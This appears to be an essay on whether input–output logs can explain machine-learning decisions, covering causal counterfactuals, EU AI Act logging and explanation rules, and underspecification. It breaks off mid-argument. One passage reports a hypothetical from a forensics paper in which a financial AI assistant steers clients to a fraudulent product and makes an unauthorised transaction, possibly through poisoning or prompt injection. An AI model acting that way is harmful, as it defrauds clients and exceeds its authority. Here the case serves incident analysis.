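# Can input–output logs explain the behaviour of machine-learning systems?

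## What do logs record, and what counts as an explanation?

A machine-learning system is software built around a model, a mathematical function that has been fitted to past examples and turns a new input into a prediction or a piece of text. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. The organisations that run them usually keep an input–output log, which records each input and output along with the time, the version of the model and sometimes a confidence score. When someone disputes a decision, this log is an obvious place to start. How well it can explain the decision depends on what it recorded and on what counts as an explanation.

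Take an invented but ordinary case. A bank's system refuses a loan and writes this entry to its log:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 12 May 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Applicant data | Income €31,000 a year; debts €9,400; 14 months in current job; 2 late payments in the past two years; loan requested €12,000 |
| Score | 0.54 |
| Decision | Refused |
| Model version | 3.2 |

The time lets the bank check the order of events, for example whether it refused the applicant before or after she corrected a mistake in her file. The applicant data are the inputs as the model received them. The score is the model's output, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely she is to repay. The bank then applies its own rule to the score, approving anything at 0.60 or above, to reach the decision. That rule is in the bank's program code, and the log doesn't record it. The version number identifies which of the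 bank's successive models produced the score.

An applicant who obtains this entry can check its figures. If her income is really €41,000, she can point out the error and ask for a new decision. If every figure is correct, she knows when the bank refused her and on what data. She still doesn't know whether it refused her because of the late payments or the short time in her job, or whether it would have approved a request for €10,000.

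### What a learned model is

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules. An older lending system might contain a line of code that refuses anyone with two or more late payments, and the lender can show that line to an applicant who asks why she was refused. Engineers produce a learned model without writing a lending rule. They give a training program many past loans with known outcomes. The program starts with more or less arbitrary numbers, uses them to compute a score for each loan, measures how far the scores are from the outcomes, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times, and the final numbers are the model's weights.

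How unreadable the weights are depends on the model. The simplest kind multiplies each input by one weight and adds up the products:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A reader can tell from the weights how each input affects the sum. If the weight on late payments is −0.4, each late payment lowers the sum by 0.4 for every applicant.

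A neural network puts at least one layer of intermediate numbers, its internal states or activations, between the inputs and the score:

hⱼ = g(Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ), and then score = σ(Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ + c)

Each hⱼ combines all the inputs, the v's are further weights, c is another constant, and g is a function with a bend in it, such as one that replaces every negative sum with zero. Because of the bend, an intermediate number may stay at zero for applicants with small debts and rise above zero for those with large ones, so a late payment may lower one applicant's score a lot and another's hardly at all. No single weight then gives the effect of a late payment. The weights and the program that applies them still determine the score, and anyone who has both can compute it. Large language models, the systems that write text, have billions of such weights in many layers.

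### Traceability and explainability

Traceability, in the narrow sense, means being able to work out afterwards which events happened, in what order, and with which data and components. The loan entry provides much of this information, but only because someone chose useful fields. *When is logging sufficient* (2025), a digital forensics paper, observes that log standards mostly specify the format of a log and rarely specify what information it should contain.

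Published definitions of traceability often ask for more than a trail of events. The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes, is fairly modest: it defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement and the check that verifies it. Organisations approximate this with ticket keys and build numbers. But the same paper cites a second definition, on which each element of a software product has to establish its reason for existing, and it objects that no instrument in the traced record adjudicates what such definitions promise. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a further version from legal and policy work, in which traceability means reconstructing which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.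 (The EU's AI Act turns part of this into a logging duty for high-risk systems.)

Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) has the most demanding definition. It requires an account of how a system works, how it was made and what it is intended for that explains why the system behaves as it does. Traceability in this sense includes explanation. The loan entry falls well short of it because it does not record who commissioned version 3.2 or which past loans were used to build it. Kroll also finds gaps between what traceability requires and the tools practitioners have.

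*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, treats traceability and explainability as separate parts of transparency. In the wording reprinted by PANELFIT, a European research project, traceability requires documenting the datasets, the labelling, the algorithms and the system's decisions, and this documentation "enables identification of the reasons why an AI-decision was erroneous". Explainability covers the technical process and the human decisions around it, and requires that people can understand and trace the system's decisions, so the two ideas depend on each other. The claim about erroneous decisions is plainly true when an input is wrong, since comparing the log with a payslip would reveal an incorrect income figure. It is much less obviously true when an application is refused because the model weighed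 correct inputs badly.

*AI RMF 1.0*, the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did so. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output given its purpose.

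Computer scientists at Berkeley had used the same two words with their meanings almost reversed. In *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017), an output is interpretable if an expert in the subject can understand it in the concepts of the field. A decision is explainable if one can identify the properties of the input that are responsible for it and can answer "what-if" questions. The refused applicant needs something close to explainability in this sense, an account of why the model gave this output rather than another. A list of everything that went into the score would not be enough, because most of it might have been the same for people whom the bank approved.

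### Four questions inside "why"

Even when "explanation" is defined, "why did the system refuse me?" can be at least four different questions, and a good answer to one may be useless for another.

The applicant probably wants to know what in her input led to the decision. Stoica and colleagues give a medical example in which someone asks which features of an organ in an X-ray, such as its size or position, led to a diagnosis, and how the diagnosis would change if those features were slightly different.

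An engineer at the bank may want to know which intermediate numbers rose between input and score, and what each contributed. NIST's "how" refers to this kind of explanation, which describes the computation. A complete and correct answer could run to thousands of figures, and the applicant could still learn nothing from it about her late payments.

How training shaped the model is a separate issue. Suppose that version 3.2 gives low scores to nearly everyone with less than two years in a job. Something in the past loans used to train it caused this pattern; perhaps they included many new employees who lost their jobs in one bad year. This history predates the applicant's form, and a regulator who suspects unfair lending would care more about it than about any one applicant. NIST similarly suggests that attributing a system's decisions to subsets of its training data can help with accountability.

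The model is only one part of the system. At the bank, a credit agency supplied the count of late payments, a programmer set the cut-off at 0.60, and a clerk may have had the power to overrule the result. Systems that use language models have more parts, typically including a prompt template (fixed text that the operator puts around each user's message), documents that a search step retrieves, tools that the model can call, and people who approve or ignore the output. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes recording how data flow through such systems. One of its examples is a smart home that adjusts itself using weather forecasts and wearable devices that infer the resident's mood. A different organisation may manage each component. According to the paper, these records reveal connections that nobody would otherwise see, but will not solve every problem of accountability.

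An invented incident shows how these questions come apart. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. They list five plausible causes:

- a poisoned fine-tuning set (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model)
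- a corrupted entry in the store of documents that the assistant consults
- a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in text the model reads
- an update of the model
- a weakness in the layer that authorises transactions

The poisoned examples enter during training, while the corrupted document and the weak authorisation are faults in the surrounding system. A prompt injection is harder to classify, because it reaches the model as input but may arrive through another component. An update replaces the weights or the settings entirely. A problem in the fine-tuning set, the document store or the update could give a client the same bad advice.

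### Cause as difference-making

All four questions ask for causes, and one idea of cause fits them all. Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, state it in its basic form: one event causes a second if the second would have failed to occur in the absence of the first. For a machine-learning system one can write the output as

Y = f(x, w, s, r)

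where x is the input, w the weights, s the rest of the system and r whatever chance enters into the run. Some factor X then explains Y if changing X, with the rest held fixed, would have changed Y. A statement about what the output would have been is a counterfactual.

If the applicant would have scored 0.63 with no late payments and everything else unchanged, then the late payments explain the refusal. If she would have scored 0.56 with three years in her job instead of 14 months, then her short employment affected the score but not the decision. The four questions differ only in what we vary. For the input question, we vary an entry in x. For the computation, we vary one of the intermediate numbers on the way to Y. For training, we vary the set of past loans, which changes w, and for the wider system, we vary a component of s, such as the cut-off.

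The simple test has known failures, as Kacianka and colleagues acknowledge. They use an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two riflemen in a firing squad both shoot a prisoner. If rifleman A had not shot, the prisoner would still have died, so by the simple test A's shot did not cause the death, and neither did B's. The same problem can arise in credit decisions. If an applicant's debts and her late payments were each enough for a refusal, removing either one would change nothing, although removing both would get her the loan. Kacianka and colleagues build on a formal definition by Pearl and Joseph Halpern, which handles such cases with a more elaborate test. Its original version also lets one ask whether A's shot would have mattered if B had not fired.

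"With the rest held fixed" also leaves a choice unstated. If the model also receives the ratio of debt to income, one has to choose whether to update that ratio when changing the income. If the ratio is left alone, the inputs describe an applicant who could not exist.

The statistician Philip Dawid, whose critique Kacianka and colleagues cite, makes the deeper objection that nobody can observe what would have happened under different conditions. This is a serious problem in medicine, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. It seems less serious for software, where one can in principle rerun the same program with one entry changed, provided one still has the program.

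In this kind of reasoning, logs serve as evidence alongside other knowledge. Kacianka and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot left alone in a room with a vase that its owner later finds in pieces. The robot's log shows that its bumper registered a collision, which could have been with the vase or just a wall. An expert might know that the robot usually hits a wall about every 30 seconds when it crosses the room and every 5 seconds when it turns, so a collision after 15 seconds suggests that it hit something unexpected. That was probably the vase, but it may have been a cat, which then took fright and jumped into the vase. A record of the robot's position every five seconds might have shown which explanation was right, but nobody had thought to include one in the log.

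The expert can connect the collision to the vase because they know how this robot moves in a room. Kacianka and colleagues call such knowledge a system model, and their scheme combines it with the log, general laws of the world, and a "background" that stands for everything the investigator doesn't know. For the loan, the corresponding knowledge would be how version 3.2 responds to late payments. The two formulas above show why an engineer cannot simply look that up in the code.

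### Three levels of access

The factors an investigator can examine, let alone change, depend on what she has access to. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. They define each level by the records the investigator has rather than by her job, because the same party may have different access in different cases.

| Access | What the investigator has | Typical investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
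| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside | An outside regulator or incident-response team |
| Grey-box | Deployment records as well: prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, configuration | A firm that deploys another company's model |
| White-box | Weights, training data and training settings as well | The company that owns the model |

Grey-box access is, on their account, the most common kind in practice. If the bank rents its scoring model from a supplier, the bank has grey-box access, the supplier has white-box access, and the applicant with her single log entry has black-box access at best. Black-box access can mean only reading an old transcript, or it can include experimenting by sending test applications to the live system.

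In the fraudulent-product incident, the financial firm can compare logs, prompts and retrieved documents, and re-run the components it controls. The model's supplier can test whether a poisoned fine-tuning set caused the behaviour. The regulator has only the harmful outputs and must use a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect its conclusions to carry materially lower confidence. They argue for this ranking from a constructed case and did not test it by giving three teams the same incident and comparing their reports.

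They also call the three levels idealised, because real access is often incomplete. An investigator may have logs without the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), or weights without training data. With weights but no training data, she could follow the whole computation from the loan application to the score of 0.54, but she could not check which past loans led the model to produce it.

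## Does European law ask for a trace or an explanation?

The bank in the loan example chose what to log, but European law will soon dictate part of that choice. The heaviest duties in the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score people's creditworthiness. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If the bank rents its scoring model, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

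The Act mostly requires a trace. Articles 12, 19 and 26 cover logs, which regulators are the most likely to read. Article 13 concerns the deployer's ability to interpret the output. Only Article 86 entitles the person affected to an explanation, so a bank with a perfect log could still owe one to an applicant.

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. For those products, the Commission may also limit some duties, including logging, where the product law protects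 people equally well.

The postponement covers Articles 12, 13, 18, 19 and 26, but not Articles 73, 74 and 86, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. This is odd, because those three articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are themselves postponed. The Act also exempts systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, except from its prohibitions, until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must nevertheless comply by 2 August 2030. Version 3.2 of the bank's model was in use in May 2026, so it could stay outside these rules unless its design changes significantly.

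### What has to be in the log

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online text, requires that high-risk systems technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. All three purposes concern supervising a system over time, and none is to explain a decision to the person who received it.

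The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. The table compares that list and the general rule with the bank's log entry.

| Field | General rule | Remote biometric identification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Not named | Start and end of each use |
| Input | Not named | Input that led to a match |
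| Output or decision | Not named | Not named, though a recorded input implies a match |
| Confidence score | Not named | Not named |
| Model version | Not named | Not named |
| Reference database | Not named | Required |
| People who verified the result | Not named | Required |

So the general rule specifies none of the five fields in the bank's entry, and even the stricter list does not include a score. If a camera system wrongly identified a passer-by, the minimum log would record her image, the database and the officers who checked the result, but it might not record how close the match was. If the system failed to recognise someone it should have, the list would not require any record of that person's image.

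A bank still couldn't comply with an almost empty log. A provider would struggle to notice that a model has become less accurate without some record of its outputs, so the three purposes will often require logging the familiar fields. But the Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and someone has to work out what level is appropriate for a system that assesses loans or reads scans.

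Two draft standards are supposed to help with this. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that refers to it. Once the EU has accepted a European standard as harmonised, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, summarises both drafts in *EU AI Act* (2025). Under the ISO/IEC draft, routine operation, automated checks and human interventions would each trigger logging. Logs would include error codes and messages, their severity, the failed operation, any retries or fallbacks, and recovery steps. They would also include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities for context. The draft gives a sample data structure but does not require a fixed schema. The European draft distinguishes changes inside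 a system, for instance in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users or a new environment.

According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft gives the most detail about errors. An engineer could use a log that follows the draft to find out why a scoring service went down. In the refused applicant's case, the error-handling fields would record no error, because version 3.2 received valid data and returned a valid score without crashing.

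Neither text was final in the middle of this year. National bodies had until 10 February 2026 to vote on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), that draft had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June, while prEN 18229-1 was only at the enquiry stage, when a European draft goes out for comment. Meanwhile, the Spanish supervisor AESIA has published the legally non-binding *12 records guide*.

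### Logging the people as well

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that software logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work on a decision together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was supposed to do what. The paper proposes recording the system's declared and actual roles, when authority passed between person and system, when someone exercised oversight, how misunderstandings were resolved, and who was responsible for the final decision.

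It illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for wrong advice its chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The chatbot's log could show the passenger's question and the answer he received, but not whether anyone at the airline had taken responsibility for checking such answers.

This seems right as a diagnosis. In the bank's case, the log entry would be the same whether a clerk who could have overruled the refusal studied the file for ten minutes or clicked through it in two seconds. The argument is more doubtful as a reading of Article 12, which asks for the identity of the people who verify a result only for biometric identification. That suggests legislators considered such a field and did not extend it to every high-risk system. The supporting cases are also illustrations, and don't measure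 how often the extra records would change an investigator's conclusion. Even a full record of the clerk's role would not explain why the model produced 0.54.

### How long the records last

Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reprints, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers. Both articles require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which may be longer than six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Data protection law in particular may require earlier deletion. Banks keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

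Article 18 sets a much longer period, ten years, for keeping documents. The technical documentation must describe the system's design and general logic, its data and tests, and relevant changes during its life. The Act sets no comparable period for keeping the model itself.

| Record | Minimum period in the Act |
| --- | --- |
| Automatically generated logs | Six months |
| Technical and quality-management documentation, declaration of conformity | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
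| Training, validation and testing data | None fixed |
| Weights of a superseded model | None fixed |

The drafters omitted weights even though they had thought of them. Annex VII, on the assessment of some high-risk systems before they go on sale, lets the outside assessor see the trained model and its relevant parameters if all other reasonable means of checking have failed. The annex gives access to the model that exists at the time, but doesn't oblige the provider to keep that model after replacing it.

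Suppose the supplier replaces version 3.2 with version 3.3 in July and deletes the old weights. When the applicant complains in September, the bank still has her log entry and the supplier still has a description of version 3.2, but neither can run that version. The Act's general record-keeping rules do not forbid deleting the old weights, although a supplier may choose to keep them.

### After a serious incident

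The requirements change after a serious incident. The provider must report it to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days for widespread infringements and serious disruptions of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, but *Article 73* requires it to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

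The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this broadly. It counts as alterations updating the software or changing the configuration of the components involved, overwriting training datasets, disabling monitoring tools, and modifying log files or decision-making algorithms. It also adopts the simple test of cause, but applies it to whether the system caused the harm. A provider may be able to answer that without knowing why the model gave the output.

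This rule comes closer than the others to preserving evidence about the model. It requires the provider to give notice before changing the model, but not to keep a permanent copy, and it does nothing about a version that the provider replaced before anyone noticed the harm. It would also do little for our applicant. The draft gives a loan denied because of an incorrect credit score as an example of indirect harm, but it would limit reports about fundamental rights to significant interference on a large scale, such as a scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

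Under *Article 74*, authorities also have full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where their tasks require it. They can obtain the source code on a reasoned request if they need it to assess conformity and if tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention the weights, and a learned model's source code may contain only the program that applies them. More general powers under EU product law, which Article 74 leaves intact, might let an authority demand the weights too, if they still exist.

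The Omnibus added a stronger power, which lets the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, order an operator to give access to its AI systems, explain them, and keep all data and documents needed to assess compliance. Such an order could plausibly cover model weights, but it cannot recover what a company has already deleted. The power applies only to systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those integrated into very large online platforms or search engines, so it is unlikely to cover the bank's credit model.

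### What the applicant is entitled to know

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, any capabilities the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. The bank might receive a manual explaining how to read a score of 0.54 and how accurate such scores have been, but this article doesn't entitle the applicant to see it.

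Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that deployers base on the output of most Annex III systems. A person subject to such a decision has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, provided that the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right exists only to the extent that no other EU law already provides it.

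For credit scoring, another law often requires an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on AI and data protection, explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Schufa* that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a third party draws strongly on it.

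In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court explained what this information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result could be sufficient.

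That last suggestion is a counterfactual, which the bank can't read from its log entry and would have to work out with the model itself. The ruling doesn't require anyone to keep old weights, but it gives companies a practical reason to do so, because a company that has deleted the model may struggle to describe the principles it "actually applied" in anything but general terms.

The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests case by case. The woman may therefore receive less information than the authority or court does.

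### The dispute over explainable AI

Commentators disagree about whether the AI Act itself requires this kind of explanation. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, argue that the Act pursues its aims through documentation and human oversight, and neither requires explainable-AI methods (techniques that produce explanations of a model's output) nor bans opaque models. They were responding to people who thought that transparent models would have to replace opaque ones, and to others who thought that explainable-AI methods would help providers comply. They add that these methods have technical limitations and are still being intensively researched, which makes them awkward to mandate.

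Article 13 supports them. It requires output that deployers can interpret, and it qualifies its references to explanatory capabilities with "where applicable". A simple manual from the provider might be enough. But they were analysing the proposed Act, and the Commission's original proposal contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. Article 86, which later added one, doesn't name a method either, so their argument about methods still holds. It is a less useful guide to what a deployer must now be able to tell someone.

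Readers of Article 86 disagree about how much the deployer must explain. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* interprets the duty narrowly, as covering the role of the AI and the content of the decision but not the logic behind it. The bank could then reply that a model scored the applicant at 0.54, below the 0.60 needed for approval, and that no clerk intervened. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, asks for more in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which says that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right is unlikely to have much practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR.

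The wider reading seems to me to fit the Act's purpose better, since according to the preamble the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant who learns only that 0.54 is less than 0.60 has nothing to contest. Still, the preamble is not binding, and "main elements of the decision" is vague enough that a bank could defend giving only that comparison. Even on the wider reading, the duty concerns what the applicant learns, so the bank can choose how to find it out.

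### Who has to prove what after an injury

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, addresses the problem through the burden of proof. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not the refusal of a loan. A patient injured because an AI system misread a scan could claim compensation under it.

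She would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court could then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal and, where appropriate, to present it in an easily understandable form. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must also presume the defect, the link or both. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

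These rules let a court reach a decision without an explanation of the model. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. The manufacturer has more reason to investigate, since a preserved model could help it show that something else caused the misreading. If it has deleted the model, the outcome is harder to predict, because weights that no longer exist are arguably not evidence "at its disposal". The presumption for failing to disclose evidence might then not apply, and the patient might have to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty.

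## What can inputs and outputs show on their own?

If a company has deleted a model or never gives outsiders access to it, the input–output log may be the only evidence of how the model behaved. The refused applicant learned little from her single entry, but a bank has many thousands of entries, and comparing them can answer questions that one entry can't. How much these comparisons can show depends on the quality of the log, so we first consider an unaltered log that records every input the model received, every output, the time and the model version.

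### What a good log establishes

A good log can often show whether an error arose before or after the model. If the logged income doesn't match the applicant's payslip, the mistake happened before the model ran, perhaps when a clerk typed in the form. If the logged score is 0.64, which is above the cut-off, and the bank still sent a refusal, something went wrong after the model ran. If the inputs are correct and the bank applied its cut-off properly, the remaining possible causes are the model and the cut-off itself.

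Logs can also show changes over time. Suppose the bank refused 30% of applicants in March and 41% in June. If June's applicants had larger debts, that may explain the rise. If applicants with similar data scored lower in June, something in the system changed, and the log's timestamps help to date the change. Scores can also stay steady while more borrowers fail to repay, a kind of drift the bank can detect only by adding later repayments to its records.

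With repayment records added, the bank can look for clusters of errors. It might find that most of its bad loans went to self-employed people. But it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can find mistaken approvals much more easily than mistaken refusals.

Comparing groups is useful enough that some laws require it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) discusses New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent auditor to check automated hiring tools for bias every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and compares the rates. If a tool selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women, the ratio is 0.75. The city's rules require auditors to use historical data from real decisions if there is enough of it, and forbid them to guess a missing race or sex. An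 employer that never asked for candidates' ethnicity may therefore have thousands of records but too little data for the audit. Even a reliable ratio doesn't show why the rates differ, since the men and women may have differed in experience or applied for different jobs.

The most informative entries are those for nearly identical cases. Suppose the log contains a second applicant whose data match the refused applicant's in every field, except that he has no late payments, and that version 3.2 gave him 0.63. If the log holds the whole input and the model always gives the same output for the same input, she too would have scored 0.63 without her late payments, because nothing else in the input differed. She can then answer her question from the log, but only because it happens to contain this match. Few applicants match her in every other field, and each extra field makes a match rarer.

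### Two rules that fit every record

A much smaller model shows what goes wrong without such twins. It receives only two facts about each applicant, whether her income is high and whether her postcode is on a favoured list. In all 1,000 of the bank's records, the applicant has either both a high income and a favoured postcode or neither.

| Income | Postcode | Records | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
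| High | Favoured | 400 | Approved |
| Low | Other | 600 | Refused |
| High | Other | 0 | Unknown |
| Low | Favoured | 0 | Unknown |

The model may approve high earners, or it may approve people from favoured postcodes. Both rules fit all 1,000 decisions in this log, but the income rule would approve a high earner from another postcode and the postcode rule would refuse them. The log also fits a rule that approves only people with both advantages, and one that approves anyone with at least one. A regulator may care a great deal which one is correct, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Another 10,000 records of the same two kinds would not show her which rule is correct, but a single approval of a high earner from another postcode would rule out the postcode rule.

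The same reasoning works for any number of yes/no features. With n features there are 2^n possible inputs. A yes/no rule has to give a decision for each of them, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. Every distinct input in the log settles one decision, while repeats settle nothing new. If the log contains m distinct inputs, then

number of rules that fit = 2^(2^n − m)

In the example, n and m are both 2, which gives the four rules above. With ten features there are 1,024 possible inputs. If a log covers 600 of them, 424 are missing, so the number of rules that fit the log is 2^424, which has 128 digits. For any missing input, exactly half of those rules approve the applicant and half refuse her.

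The formula assumes a single model that never changes and always gives the same output for the same input. Under that assumption, a log covering all 1,024 inputs would show what the model does with every possible applicant. But 30 two-valued features would give more than a billion possible inputs, and a feature such as income has far more than two values.

### Are simpler rules likelier?

The 2^424 rules are not equally likely. Nearly all of them are long lists of arbitrary exceptions, whereas training usually produces more regular patterns. A short rule that fits 600 different cases will therefore probably fit the next one too. This is a good reply to the counting argument, and people in most fields learn from records this way. An investigator who knows that the model is a simple weighted sum may even be able to recover its weights from the scores. But simplicity doesn't help an investigator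 choose between the income rule and the postcode rule, because they are equally simple.

Inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify a rule, even a simple one whose exact form is known. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D, the number of days they remain infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data reveal that difference but neither number on its own. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. But under the model's equations, about 23% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second.

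D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test examples. To find out how common this is, they trained neural networks repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random elements of training. Fifty image classifiers trained this way had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, their average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

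Some of the differences could matter a lot in practice. The same researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them did about equally well on the ordinary test. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to the same sentence about a woman or about a man, and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between the answers and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others. In another experiment, two networks that detect diabetic eye disease gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four types of camera in their training data, but not for a fifth type. A hospital with only the first four types could not have learned of this difference from its log.

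The fifty classifiers had similar accuracy, but any two of them disagreed on about 16% of ordinary photographs, so an investigator who had both could tell from a log which one had produced it. The results therefore don't show that two models can produce identical logs, but they do weaken the argument from simplicity. All fifty had the same design, training photographs and training method. Any bias towards simple rules in that method applied to all of them, yet it did not determine how accurately they classified pixelated photographs.

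The simpler rule can also be the wrong one. In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has no real connection with it. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of recently published systems. They took 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital and 408 positive ones from scientific publications and websites. The source of an image therefore matched its diagnosis perfectly, as income matched postcode in the loan example, so a network could get every answer right by recognising where the image came from.

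The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks relied partly on the markers that radiographers place on an X-ray to distinguish left from right, which differed in style between the two sources. Simpler models did no better on the Spanish images. The researchers also considered whether "positive" meant something different in the two collections, but the gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

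A log of these networks' work on the original sources would have contained mostly correct diagnoses. It would also have contained every X-ray in full, including the marker, but a reader could not have told from it which part of the image affected the diagnosis. Records from elsewhere help only partly, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, were present in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, although they did not measure how much of the performance that remained in Spain also came from shortcuts.

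An investigator can sometimes discover such a coincidence from the records alone. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that search collections of X-rays for particular shortcuts. The models detected differences in sharpness and contrast that revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. If a bank searched its log in the same way and found that income and postcode always coincide, it would know not to trust either rule.

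### Where causal inference fails

The warning that correlation is not causation does not explain these problems when the log contains the model's whole input.

The warning makes sense in medicine, where patients who take a drug are often sicker than those who don't, so they may do worse even if the drug helps. The severity of their illness is a confounder, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. A confounder can make P(Y | X = x), the distribution of the outcome Y among cases where X happened to equal x, differ from P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution we would get by setting X to x.

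A model's output has fewer possible causes. In the formula Y = f(x, w, s, r), suppose that the weights w and the rest of the system s stay the same, and that the chance element r does not depend on the input. Then nothing about the applicant can affect the score except through x. Poor health may have reduced her income, but the model receives only the income figure. If the log holds the whole of x, then for every input it contains

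P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | do(X = x))

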